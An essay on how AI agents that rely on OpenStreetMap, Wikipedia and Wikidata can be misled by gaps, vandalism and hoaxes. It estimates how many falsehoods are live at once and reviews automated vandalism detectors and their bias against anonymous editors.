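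What an agent finds also depends on the language it searches in. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, analysed 5.4 million research articles that Wikipedia cites. Editions in other languages cited 2.3 million publications that the English edition did not. The study covers scholarly references and not places, but an agent that looks for a Brazilian hospital only in English may similarly miss an article that exists in Portuguese. Wikidata has one item per subject, shared across languages, but each language has its own labels, so a search for an English name can fail if nobody has entered one.

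In small languages, the problem is often that an article exists but is unreliable. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and machine translations have swamped many of the smaller ones, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Such an edition would look well covered if coverage were measured by the number of articles.

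In an extreme case, people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and one article gave Canada's population as 41. MIT Technology Review reports that when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took over managing the edition, he began by deleting nearly everything. He probably improved the encyclopedia, but someone with worse motives would have been just as free to change an edition with so few active editors. On the much larger Croatian Wikipedia, a small group of nationalist administrators controlled articles on politically sensitive subjects for most of the 2010s.

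Larger editions have more people to catch bad translations. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors restricted some contributors paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations had introduced errors. An edition with three regular editors can't check as many articles. If a mistranslation turns "the east entrance has no steps" into "there is no east entrance", a local reader might notice, but an agent has no obvious reason to doubt it.

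### What an empty result means

When a search for clinics returns nothing, the agent has learned only that the map has no matching record. It can easily conclude from this that there is no clinic, but that conclusion relies on what computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from a database as false. The assumption is safe for an airline's passenger list because the airline makes sure that everyone on the plane is listed, but nobody makes sure that OpenStreetMap or Wikidata is complete.

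How much an empty result proves depends on completeness and on how likely the clinic was in the first place. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the neighbourhood has a clinic, and let *c* be the completeness of clinics in the data, so that an existing clinic has a record with probability *c*. Assume that the data has no false records. The search can then come back empty in two ways:

- The clinic exists but has no record, with probability *p*(1 − *c*).
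- There is no clinic, with probability 1 − *p*.

Together these make 1 − *pc*. The chance that the clinic exists, given that the search found nothing, is the first probability divided by the total:

P(exists | no record) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If 500 of 1,000 neighbourhoods have a clinic, *p* = 0.5. A map with 90% of the clinics lacks 50 of them. The search finds nothing in those 50 neighbourhoods or in the 500 without a clinic, so 50 of the 550 empty results, or 9%, are wrong. A map with only 20% of the clinics lacks 400, so 400 of the 900 empty results, or 44%, are wrong. With that map, an empty result lowers the probability that a neighbourhood has a clinic only from 50% to 44%.

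| Chance of a clinic before the search | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 44% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% | 88% |

People are most likely to get the bottom row wrong. In a busy district that almost certainly has a clinic, an empty result still leaves the odds that one exists close to even, although the map includes nine out of ten clinics. It is reasonable there to suspect a problem with the map or the search.

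*c* has to measure coverage of clinics, not of buildings or roads, and it has to account for clinics the query misses. If the map has 80% of the clinics but the agent's query finds only three-quarters of those, perhaps because it covers only nodes and skips buildings, then *c* is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. With *p* = 0.5, the chance that a clinic exists despite the empty result rises from 17% to 29%. An agent can reduce the number of clinics its query misses, without any new mapping, by searching for both nodes and buildings and for related tags such as amenity=doctors.

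To estimate *c*, an operator can take 50 clinics at random from an official register and run the agent's own query for each one. If the query finds 30 of them, *c* is about 0.6. The register may leave out small private clinics, which mappers are also more likely to overlook, so the true value could be lower. Where no register exists, the operator can try the tools and maps for judging completeness listed on the OpenStreetMap Wiki, including a website that compares the map's features with official data. Most of these cover roads, buildings or villages, so they give only indirect evidence about clinics.

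The same formula applies to obstacles, where the mistake is more dangerous. Suppose that 10% of the footpaths in a hilly district have steps, and that mappers have recorded the steps on 30% of those. A path with no recorded steps still has about a 7% chance of having some. If the route to the clinic uses five such paths, and they are independent, the chance of at least one unrecorded flight of steps is about 31%.

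A missing wheelchair tag calls for different reasoning, because mappers can set the tag to yes or no. If they are equally likely to tag accessible and inaccessible entrances, a missing tag doesn't change the chance that a door is step-free. If they mostly tag accessible ones, a missing tag is weak evidence of steps. This depends on local habit, which an operator can check by visiting some of the untagged clinics.

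### How agents handle missing information

An agent could avoid the error by reporting only that it found no record. Dihan, Hassan and colleagues tested something similar in *MapEval* (2025), a set of 700 multiple-choice questions about places and routes. Some questions had no answer in the map data, and the correct choice was to say so. When agents had to fetch the data themselves, they scored between 5% and 65% on the 20 questions of this kind, depending on the model. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Two people who were given the data scored 65% on the same questions, so recognising a gap isn't easy for humans either.

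Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a gap. Dihan and colleagues describe a place whose record lists lunch and dinner. When asked whether it serves breakfast, many models answered that they didn't have enough information. The researchers treat this as a failure of common sense, because a person would conclude that it doesn't. That is a fair guess for a restaurant, and a wrong one does little harm. But a developer who trained an agent to reason this way would be teaching it the closed-world assumption. The agent would then conclude that a clinic has steps at its entrance if the record lists a lift and an accessible toilet but doesn't describe the entrance, and that a footpath is clear if no steps are recorded.

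A later study tried to find out how often the data is to blame when a map agent fails. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-Agent*, built an agent that turns a question into a plan of map operations and then carries it out. They examined 68 of its wrong answers on the *MapEval* questions by hand:

| Cause | Share of the 68 failures |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 45.6% |
| Search results that did not match the question | 33.8% |
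| Misunderstanding the concepts in the question | 10.3% |
| Choosing a wrong answer after correct operations | 10.3% |

Data quality accounts for 31 of the 68 failures. *MapEval* uses Google Maps responses stored in advance, so that every agent sees the same ones. Because this data is commercial, the figure doesn't measure the risk of using community-edited data.

The category is also narrower than its name implies. As in *LimoBench*, the correct answers came from the same data the agents used, so false records were unlikely to show up as failures. Bao and colleagues describe the two largest categories as cases where the map service returned incomplete data or results that didn't match.

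They also tested their agent on *MapQA*, a set of 3,154 questions that other researchers had built from OpenStreetMap data for Southern California and Illinois. The agent's best version answered 62.45% correctly, but they didn't analyze the causes of its errors on this set. Such an analysis would have missed the case that matters most for the clinic search, a clinic that nobody has mapped, because questions drawn from a map's own records are only about places the map already has.

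## Estimating how much deliberate falsification is live

Gaps in the data mostly reflect where volunteers live and what they choose to map. When someone deliberately falsifies data, their motive influences which records they change and how long the changes survive. The risk to an agent depends on how many false records are live when it queries the data, which can be far more than people add on any one day.

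Counts of vandalism are hard to compare because researchers define it differently. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism detection* applies the word only to people who intentionally ignore the community's norms, and treats simple mistakes separately. Neis (2017), in *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, includes only intentional edits such as mass deletions and "graffiti", meaning shapes scrawled across the map. Some other research includes accidental damage. A changeset records what someone changed but not why, so every count depends partly on guesses about intent.

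### Motives and visibility

| Kind | What the editor wants | How easy it is to notice | A possible case on the clinic trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defacement | Attention, or to offend | Very easy, since it fails if nobody sees it | The clinic's name is an obscenity |
| Game advantage | A better map to play on | Harder, since the object looks ordinary | A footpath runs through a wall |
| Commercial promotion | Customers | Anything from obvious advertising to one false value | The owner enters wheelchair=yes for a door with two steps |
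| Political slant | To change what readers believe | Hard, since each sentence may have a source | An article on a hospital in a disputed city uses one side's terms |
| Long-running hoax | To make readers believe an invention | Very hard, since the editor imitates real entries | The clinic does not exist |

Players of Pokémon Go, a phone game in which people walk around catching virtual creatures, are the best-studied group. The game uses OpenStreetMap as its background map. *Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap* (Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues, 2019) reports that footpaths influence where creatures appear and that land use affects which kinds a player meets. This gives players a reason to map features that would help them in the game, whether or not those features exist. OpenStreetMap's history of the episode describes invented parks and deleted schools, but also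 many players who added real buildings and roads in good faith. An invented footpath is worse for a wheelchair user than a rude label, because a routing program may send them along it.

### Three confirmed cases and a probable one

On 10 August 2018, an OpenStreetMap user renamed New York and several of its landmarks after neo-Nazi and alt-right memes. Volunteers fixed the map within two hours and blocked the account, according to OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018). But the edits had already entered the review process of Mapbox, which supplies maps to other companies' apps. According to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018), Mapbox flagged the edits on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved the city's new name by mistake, and two weeks later users of Snapchat, Foursquare and Citi Bike saw an antisemitic slur in place of "New York".

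Villarreal (2018), in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, reports that the same person had tried to make more than 80 changes and that Mapbox stopped all but this one. According to Gundersen's *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Mapbox's account of the failure, the slur was public for four hours. Mapbox fixed the label 57 minutes after a customer first reported it, so it had been public for about three hours before that report. The label appeared at 4:30 in the morning in New York, which may explain the delay, but few people would report a wrong wheelchair tag at any time of day.

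OpenStreetMap said in a statement that the original edit was made a month before the news broke, but a member of its data working group told reporters it was 20 days before, according to TechSpot (2018). The 20-day figure fits an edit date of 10 August.

Edits in January 2012 were much less conspicuous. Maron, Slater and Coast (2012), in *Google IP Vandalizing OpenStreetMap*, accused two accounts, both using a Google internet address in India, of vandalising the map in London, New York and elsewhere. Their examples included reversed and deleted one-way streets and a fake Olympic stadium. The most obvious edits began around Thursday 12 January. Administrators blocked one account for a day on Friday, and it resumed on Monday.

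A reversed one-way street is still a valid record, so someone has to know the street or become suspicious of the account to find out that it is false. Changing wheelchair=no to wheelchair=yes is the same kind of edit.

The project's administrators disagreed about how serious this was. The Register's *Google accused of vandalising OpenStreetMap* (2012) quotes Tom Hughes, who had discovered the edits and saw no evidence that they differed from the many other bogus edits, accidental or deliberate, that the project received "all the time". Google replied that the two people were contractors "acting on their own behalf" and no longer worked on its projects, according to UPI (2012). Hughes was right that nothing pointed to a corporate plot, and Maron and colleagues wrote that they were not alleging one. But an account that carries on after a warning and a block is hard to explain as an accident.

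The Zhemao hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia lasted far longer, from 2010 to 2022. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that a contributor known as Zhemao wrote several million words of invented history, most of it Russian. She created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more. She used at least four accounts, which lent one another credibility, and claimed on her profile to have a degree in Russian history, which she later admitted was false.

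A novelist called Yifan found the hoax by chance while looking for ideas. He read about a great silver mine at Kashin, where some 30,000 slaves had supposedly worked. The mine was invented, though Kashin is a real town. When he looked further, he found that the Russian articles on the period were shorter than the Chinese ones or did not exist, and that a footnote about medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

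Comparing that footnote with its source would have exposed the mismatch years earlier. Counting contributors would not have helped, because some of the apparent reviewers were accounts run by Zhemao herself. By 17 June 2022, editors had deleted most of her articles. They warned in a notice that affected entries might remain and that the false information might have spread to other platforms.

A well-known incident with a voice assistant was probably vandalism too, but this is unconfirmed. In December 2019, a user asked Amazon's Alexa about the cardiac cycle and heard a passage that encouraged suicide. Amazon said it had corrected an error, according to The Washington Times (2019). The user said Alexa had told her it was reading from Wikipedia, and International Business Times' *Amazon Echo goes off-script and instructs user to commit suicide* treats a vandalised article as the likely cause.

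### Political slant

Editors can slant an article without writing anything false, by choosing sources from one side, leaving out context or stating a disputed claim as fact. They may believe the result is fair. Much of this does not meet the definition of vandalism, and checking each sentence against its footnote may not reveal a problem.

Lir (2026), in *Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning*, published by the Israeli think tank INSS, argues that a coordinated network of about 100 editors hostile to Israel has reshaped English Wikipedia's articles on Israel, Zionism and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and that AI systems repeat the bias to people who never open Wikipedia. She points to an editor who made more than 25,900 article edits before being permanently banned in February 2026. She also interviewed 19 veteran Jewish editors, who described coordinated attacks and some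 of whom stopped editing the subject. She cites Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, who objected in November 2025 that the article "Gaza genocide" stated a disputed claim in Wikipedia's own voice.

Lir is a party to the dispute. She founded a project on bias in Wikipedia, and she recommends that the Israeli state respond with diplomatic, legal and regulatory pressure. The similar editing patterns she reports could come from a coordinated network, but they could also come from people who share an opinion and read the same newspapers. Her interviews show how one group of editors experienced the conflict, but they don't measure how often the articles are wrong. Lir also compares Wikipedia's article on Zionism with those in two rival encyclopedias, Grokipedia and Justapedia, and finds the rivals balanced. The articles do differ, but another reader could just as easily conclude that the rivals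 are slanted.

Several other editors fiercely opposed Wales's view, and there was a formal request to bar him from the topic. Lir also records that Wikipedia has banned several prominent editors for biased editing about the conflict, and that its Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that rules on disputes, has tightened restrictions on sensitive topics. Those decisions support her claim that some editors broke the rules, but they don't establish that a network of 100 exists or that its members' articles are false.

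A small group can capture an edition of Wikipedia, as nationalist administrators did with the Croatian one. English Wikipedia has many more editors, including organised critics of the articles in question, which makes capture harder but not impossible. None of this evidence gives a rate of slanted articles. The estimates below leave out slant because the location of a clinic's entrance is seldom political.

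### How many false edits arrive

The best-known estimate of vandalism in OpenStreetMap comes from Mapbox's *Validating every change* (2018), a talk at the project's annual conference about two weeks before the New York edit. Mapbox put the daily volume at 30,000 changesets and judged 0.2% of them (60 a day) to be vandalism and another 2% (600 a day) to be low quality. Gundersen's figure of around 50 blocked incidents on an average day is similar, but it comes from the same company's review process, so it isn't independent confirmation.

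For every million changes, Mapbox counted:

| Problem | Number per million changes |
|---|---|
| Incorrect labels | 570 |
| Editing failures, such as a node dragged by accident | 300 |
| Spam | 160 |
| Harmful deletions | 100 |
| Obscene labels | 50 |
| Graffiti | 20 |

Spam was more than twice as common as obscene labels and graffiti combined, so the vandalism that makes the news is a poor guide to the rest. Incorrect labels outnumbered the last four categories combined, though some of the incorrect labels may also have been deliberate.

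The 0.2% figure is less reliable than its popularity suggests. The slides give no margin of error, and one applies the percentage to changesets while another applies it to edits, even though a changeset can contain one edit or thousands. The figure is also more than eight years old and predates edits by AI agents. The most important limit for the clinic trip is that Mapbox's reviewers looked at shapes, labels, hierarchy and primary tags, which probably don't include wheelchair tags. Even if a reviewer had seen a wheelchair tag, they couldn't have judged from a desk whether it was true.

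Neis looked more closely at a smaller number of edits, examining roughly 1,200 changesets between 5 January and 12 February 2017 and commenting on 283 of them. About 45% of those 283, or 127, were related to vandalism. He searched where he expected trouble, among deletions, invented data from new contributors and Pokémon edits, so these numbers can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole map, but they suggest that one volunteer could find about three cases a day.

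The replies Neis received also show that judgements of intent are uncertain. Only 20 came from the people whose changesets he had questioned. They typically said "thank you" or that they hadn't known the changes would go into the live database. A fictitious clinic may therefore be the work of someone who thought they were practising. It is as dangerous to a patient as a deliberate fake, but the contributor would probably remove it if asked.

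### How long false edits last

Early evidence on how quickly vandalism is removed comes from OpenStreetMap, where researchers manually reviewed 204 temporary user blocks from October 2009 to July 2012 and found 51 cases of vandalised data. Vandals deleted real objects in 43% of the cases, invented objects in 33% and altered existing ones in 33%, with some overlap. About three-quarters of the vandals were new to the project. Other mappers reversed 63% of the vandalism within a day and 76.5% within two days, but the slowest repair took 29 days.

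That sample included only people who had done something conspicuous enough to be blocked. Juhász and colleagues reached a wider group by searching changeset comments for "Pokémon" together with words such as "revert" or "remove". They traced each repair back to the changeset that had done the damage and calculated the time between the two. They identified 676 vandals, whose accounts had a median age of 35 minutes, and 148 people who repaired the damage, who had been on the project for a median of 4.8 years.

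Half of the vandalism was gone within 8.5 hours, and two-thirds within a day. The mean time on the map was about 19 days because a few edits lasted much longer, up to about two years. About 16.5% of the vandalised objects stayed on the map for more than a week.

Juhász, Novack and colleagues (2020), in *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games*, found that the community became faster at finding and fixing these edits. Part of that trend may be an artefact of when the data ends. A false park drawn a month before that date can appear in the data only if someone removed it within the month, while one drawn two years earlier can appear even if it lasted much longer.

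Wikipedia has the largest record of hoaxes. In *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Kumar, West and Leskovec studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted after discussion. Since November 2007, trusted editors have checked new articles in a process called patrolling. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this check.

| Falsehoods studied | Caught within a day | The slowest cases |
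|---|---|---|
| Vandalism by blocked OpenStreetMap users, 2009–2012 | 63% | 29 days |
| Pokémon vandalism in OpenStreetMap | About 67% | About 2 years |
| Hoax articles on English Wikipedia | 92% | 1% lasted more than a year |

The comparison slightly favors Wikipedia, because its times are measured to when someone flags the article rather than when an administrator deletes it, usually within a day of the flag. New Wikipedia articles also pass through a queue that editors watch, whereas an OpenStreetMap edit can go live without anyone having looked at it.

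Detection of hoaxes on Wikipedia slowed sharply after the first day. A hoax that had survived one day had a 90% chance of surviving another, a 50% chance of lasting at least one more month and an 18% chance of lasting at least one more year. The longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to keep surviving. Most likely, editors remove the hoaxes that are easiest to spot first, leaving those that look like ordinary articles or that hardly anyone reads.

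Kumar and colleagues found that the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three page views a day, but 24 of them got more than 10,000 views each before they were discovered. One, about an invented "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years. People reportedly travelled to Balboa Island in California to study a language that existed only in a hoax article.

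These are all entire articles about things that don't exist. A false sentence in an otherwise correct article is harder to study, because Wikipedia has no way to mark a single fact as a hoax. A falsified record for the clinic trip would be more like that sentence, with one false value attached to a real building.

### From daily arrivals to live falsehoods

The number of falsehoods live at a given moment depends on both the arrival rate and the lifetime. Let *λ* be the number of false edits that arrive per day and *W* their mean lifetime in days. Over a long period of *T* days, *λT* false edits arrive. Each is live for *W* days on average, so together they add up to *λTW* days of being live. Dividing by the length of the period gives the average number live at once:

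*N* = *λW*

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, there are five customers inside on average. The law works as long as the arrival rate and the lifetimes stay roughly stable.

Suppose that people make 100 false edits a day. Volunteers remove 90 of them after an hour and the other 10 after 30 days:

- The short-lived edits contribute 90 × 1/24, or 3.75, to the number live at any moment.
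- The long-lived ones contribute 10 × 30, or 300.

About 304 false edits are live at any one time, and nearly 99% of them are long-lived, even though the median lifetime of all false edits is one hour. Multiplying the arrival rate by that median gives only about four live edits, which is too low by a factor of more than 70.

Removing obvious vandalism in a minute instead of an hour would reduce the number of live edits by at most 3.75, whereas finding the long-lived edits in 15 days instead of 30 would reduce it by 150. Fast removal still matters for heavily read pages, which thousands of people can read in an hour, but it does little for an agent that looks up an obscure clinic.

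The survival figures from Kumar and colleagues allow a rough calculation with real data. Take 100 hoaxes and count how many are still live at the end of each period. At least that many were live throughout it:

| Time since the patrol check | Still live at the end | Minimum days live, all hoaxes together |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10 | 0.4 |
| Rest of the first day | 8 | 8 |
| Rest of the first week | 6 | 36 |
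| Rest of the first month | 4 | 92 |
| Rest of the first year | 1 | 335 |

The total is about 471 days for 100 hoaxes, so the mean lifetime is at least 4.7 days, even though the median is under an hour. If the 21,218 hoaxes arrived over about eight years, the rate was a little over seven a day. Multiplying this rate by the mean lifetime gives at least 34 live hoax articles at any time, counting only those that editors eventually caught.

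An agent that ignored every article less than a day old could still come across nearly all the hoaxes live at a given moment, because fewer than 3% of them are that young. The rule therefore helps less than one might expect from the 92% figure, which is the share of these hoaxes the agent would avoid on the day they appeared.

A similar estimate for OpenStreetMap has to combine numbers from different studies. If 60 changesets are vandalised a day and they last as long on average as the Pokémon edits (a mean of 19 days), about 1,140 would be live at once. The median lifetime of 8.5 hours would give about 21, but the mean is the right average for this calculation. Pokémon vandalism may last longer or shorter than spam or false tags, and a single changeset can damage one object or hundreds, so the estimate of 1,140 is reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

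### Falsehoods that nobody has found

All these lifetimes come from falsehoods that someone caught. If Kumar and colleagues had studied Chinese Wikipedia in 2016, they would have treated the articles Zhemao had written by then as genuine. On the English edition, they found previously unknown hoaxes by running a detector over its history, so their original list was incomplete.

Even a tiny share of falsehoods can eventually make up most of the total if they are never found. If the example above also included one false edit a day that nobody ever found, there would be 365 of these after a year, more than all the others together, and about 3,650 after ten years. Little's law gives no fixed total for them, because the number keeps growing until somebody starts looking for old falsehoods as well as new ones.

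Comparing two independent searches gives some idea of how many falsehoods both missed. Suppose two reviewers separately go through a year of changes to a city's wheelchair tags. One finds 12 deliberate falsehoods, the other finds 10, and 8 appear in both sets. The second reviewer caught 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also caught two-thirds of all the falsehoods, the total is 10 divided by two-thirds, or 15. The reviewers found 14 between them, so they probably missed one.

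This estimate assumes that every falsehood is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Both reviewers will spot an account that changed 40 clinic entries in ten minutes, but they may both miss an owner who changed only their own clinic's entry. The estimate is therefore likely too low.

For the clinic trip, if people falsify 15 of the city's wheelchair tags a year and each false tag lasts 50 days on average, the formula gives 15/365 × 50, or about two false tags live at any time. In a city with 500 clinics tagged wheelchair=yes, that is 0.4% of them, far below the rate of honest error that a survey might find.

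Visiting the clinics is the only way to catch a false tag that leaves no suspicious trace in the editing history, but when only two of 500 tags are false, a survey of 100 randomly chosen clinics would miss both about 64% of the time. The share of trips affected can also be higher than the 0.4% of clinics with false tags, because a business that falsifies its own tag is trying to attract patients. If the two clinics receive a tenth of the agent's bookings, one passenger in ten arrives at a door with steps.

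## Screening edits with automated detectors

Checking doors is a slow way to find two false tags among 500, so volunteer projects also look for vandalism in the edits themselves. OpenStreetMap and Wikidata receive far more edits than people can read, and an automated detector picks out the ones that most need a reader. Most detectors work in four steps:

1. Describe each edit with a set of numbers, called features. Some cover the change itself, such as how many objects it deletes. Others cover the user, such as the account's age, or the context, such as how many people have edited the object before.
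2. Feed the features to a classifier, a program trained on past edits with a label of "vandalism" or "not vandalism". It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1.
3. Flag every edit whose score is above a chosen threshold.
4. Have a volunteer, known as a patroller, review the flagged edits and undo the bad ones.

Recall is the share of bad edits that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged edits that are bad. Lowering the threshold for flagging an edit raises recall but usually lowers precision. The right balance depends on whether a bot or a person acts on the flagged edits. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) suggests a precision of 90% to 99% for a bot that undoes edits by itself. Human patrollers can tolerate many more false alarms, as long as the detector misses few bad edits.

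### Two detectors for OpenStreetMap

OSMWatchman, from 2020, is a random forest designed to detect vandalised buildings. Its developers had no collection of real map vandalism to train it on, so they created their own by adding or altering 178 buildings in extracts of the map for four places in France and Germany. These included huge buildings that covered their neighbours, ordinary-looking buildings on empty land, and shops with a smiley for a name. The developers also invented the vandals and gave most of them a poor record as contributors.

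The features included a building's perimeter and compactness, whether it stood in a forest or a lake, the proportion of special characters in its tags, and a trust score for its contributor. The detector found these shares of the fakes:

| Trained on | Aubervilliers | Stuhr | Lannilis | Heilsbronn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubervilliers (urban France) | 100% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Stuhr (Germany) | 36% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
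| Both | 97% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

Lannilis and Heilsbronn are rural, and the detector found nothing there whichever data it had trained on. Buildings have different shapes in the countryside, and fewer people edit them, so the patterns from a Paris suburb did not apply. Even in Pantin, next to Aubervilliers, the detector raised false alarms because some buildings had a website address in their tags, and it counted the slashes and dots as special characters. A clinic that links to its own website could look vandalised for the same reason.

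In *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022) trained a detector called Ovid on real cases of vandalism. They searched the map's history from 2014 to 2019 for repairs whose comments mentioned "vandalism", then looked for the changeset where the damage was done. They accepted a match only if the comment gave that changeset's number, or if the repair deleted an object that only one user had ever edited. This produced about 9,100 vandalism changesets, and they added the same number of other changesets chosen at random.

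Ovid scores whole changesets, which creates a difficulty, because a single bad edit can sit among many harmless ones. A simple average would dilute it. Ovid uses attention, a technique from language models, to give some edits more weight than others. It turns the features of the user and the changeset into a list of numbers *q*, and the features of each edit *i* into a list *k*ᵢ of the same length *d*. The weight of edit *i* is then:

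*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

The weights add up to 1. If the expression inside the exponential is 0 for two edits and 3 for a third, the third gets 91% of the weight. Ovid passes the weighted sum of the edits, with the user and changeset features, to the layers that calculate the score. Training sets the numbers that determine which edits get the most weight. For large changesets, Ovid skips this step and uses only the user and changeset features. The researchers tried cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 edits, so Ovid would not individually assess a false tag in a changeset of 40.

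They tested Ovid on changesets by users who were not in the training data, and on a second set that included about 1,000 incidents the OpenStreetMap community had identified by hand. They also retrained OSMWatchman on the same real cases:

| Detector | Precision, first set | Recall, first set | Precision, second set | Recall, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSMWatchman | 78% | 71% | 58% | 32% |
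| Ovid | 80% | 83% | 70% | 71% |

Ovid is clearly better, especially on the second set. (The rule-based prototype from 2012 flagged almost everything.) But Tempelmeier and Demidova separated their training and test data by user, not by region, so the results don't show how Ovid would do in a city with little recorded vandalism. Ovid's features include latitude and longitude, so location alone can change a score.

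When the researchers removed the user features, accuracy on the second set fell from 70% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they removed the features of the individual edits, accuracy rose slightly, to 72%. The edit features did help on the first set, but on this evidence Ovid depends more on who made a change than on what the change was.

### The 2017 Wikidata classifier

Wikidata's best-known detector has the same dependence. Sarabadani and colleagues took 500,000 human edits from 2015 and labelled 622 of them as vandalism. These were ordinary edits by users without special rights that someone later undid. The researchers read 100 of the 622 and judged 68 to be vandalism, 24 to be honest but damaging, and 8 to be fine.

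"Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata" describes a random forest classifier whose features include typical patterns of vandalism gathered from Wikidata's users, such as a change to a person's gender, citizenship or sports team. On about 99,000 edits held out for testing, it caught 89% of the vandalism while flagging about 2% of all edits, so patrollers could skip the other 98%. Without the features describing the user who made each edit, no threshold caught at least 75% of the vandalism while saving patrollers any work.

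The labels helped produce this result. The researchers labeled edits by trusted users as harmless even if someone had reverted them, and the detector then used trusted status as a feature. They found no vandalism in a sample of 100 such reverts, so the rule was reasonable. But a detector trained this way has no examples of a trusted account that starts falsifying data.

As a further check, they scored another 10,000 edits and found 17 cases of vandalism, all among the 100 highest-scoring edits. They read only those 100, every reverted edit and samples of the rest, so they could have missed some cases.

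A detector can also lose accuracy over time. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Crescenzi, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) describes the detector that won a contest that year. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad edit a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.99 on edits from March and April 2016 but only 0.947 on edits from the next two months. The researchers looked for a mistake that would explain the drop and didn't find one. The vandalism itself may have changed, since they had already seen its rate fall sharply in 2015.

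### Bias against new and anonymous editors

Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, measured how this reliance on user features affects people who edit in good faith. WDVD, a leading research detector, gave harmless edits by anonymous users an average vandalism score 311 times higher than harmless edits by registered users. For ORES, the Wikimedia service that hosted the 2017 classifier, the ratio was 133. In one case, an anonymous user and a registered user entered the same statement about where a German politician died, and WDVD scored the anonymous version about 900 times higher.

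The scores do reflect a real difference. About 9% of anonymous edits in the data were vandalism, compared with 0.03% of edits by registered users. But the other 91% of anonymous edits were harmless, and the detector had few features that could separate them from the vandalism.

Human reviewers were also biased against anonymous users. Heindorf and colleagues used a sample of edits that someone had judged without knowing whether each author was registered. Reviewers had wrongly reverted 103 of the 126 harmless edits by anonymous users, but only 42 of the 977 by registered users. These rates aren't typical, because reverted edits made up a far larger share of the sample than of Wikidata as a whole. But the odds of a wrongful revert were about 100 times higher for anonymous users, and oversampling reverts doesn't distort that comparison. Wrongful reverts also become training labels for the next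 detector. When the researchers replaced the automatic labels with careful human ones, WDVD's ratio fell from 311 to 143.

Their own detector, FAIR-S, uses no user features and lowered the ratio to 11.9. Its features include how often a property appears and how many people have edited the item.

The bias affects agents as well as editors. If a patient finds two steps at the clinic's door and corrects the Wikidata item without logging in, these detectors will tend to treat the edit as more suspicious than one by the clinic's owner, who has a three-year-old account and hundreds of edits. An agent that ignored high-scoring edits would therefore tend to reject the correction and keep the owner's false claim.

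### Reading the content of an edit

A detector that could evaluate the content of an edit would rely less on who made the edit. In 2017, a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem on Wikidata to "Despacito", a pop song, and iPhone users who asked for the anthem got that answer. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and presents Graph2Text, a detector that could take into account how odd such a claim is.

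The system first turns every change into text, replacing Wikidata's numbered identifiers with English names and adding a word for the type of change. A multilingual language model then scores each change, and a second classifier combines the average score with facts about the edit and its author. The researchers trained the system on edits from September 2021 onwards and tested it on the last three months of a two-year period, where its AUC was 0.924. To find 99% of the reverted edits, patrollers would have to read 29% of all edits, compared with 55% if they used ORES.

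A version that used only the edit's content did about as well as one that used only metadata, such as the age of the account. That is a real improvement on the 2017 classifier, which was close to useless without user features. The content-only version was also the fairest. It flagged anonymous users' edits about twice as often as registered users' edits, compared with 4.4 times as often for the full system and 5.7 times for ORES. Some of that difference is justified, since anonymous users commit more vandalism. The researchers chose the full system because it was more accurate and also worked on edits whose content it couldn't process.

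Some edits, including changes to qualifiers and ranks, give the language model no text to evaluate. This happens, for example, when someone promotes a clinic's old address to "preferred". The improvement over ORES was also smaller for text in languages other than English, where vandalism lasts more than twice as long as in English.

### Wikipedia's languages

Wikipedia has a similar detector. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained a single model on 47 languages to predict whether an edit will be reverted. It combines language-model scores for inserted, removed and altered text with information about the user. In the languages that ORES also covered, its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for ORES. With the threshold set to catch 75% of reverted edits, 28% of its flags were correct, compared with 22% for ORES. A rule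 that flagged every anonymous edit had an AUC of 0.75.

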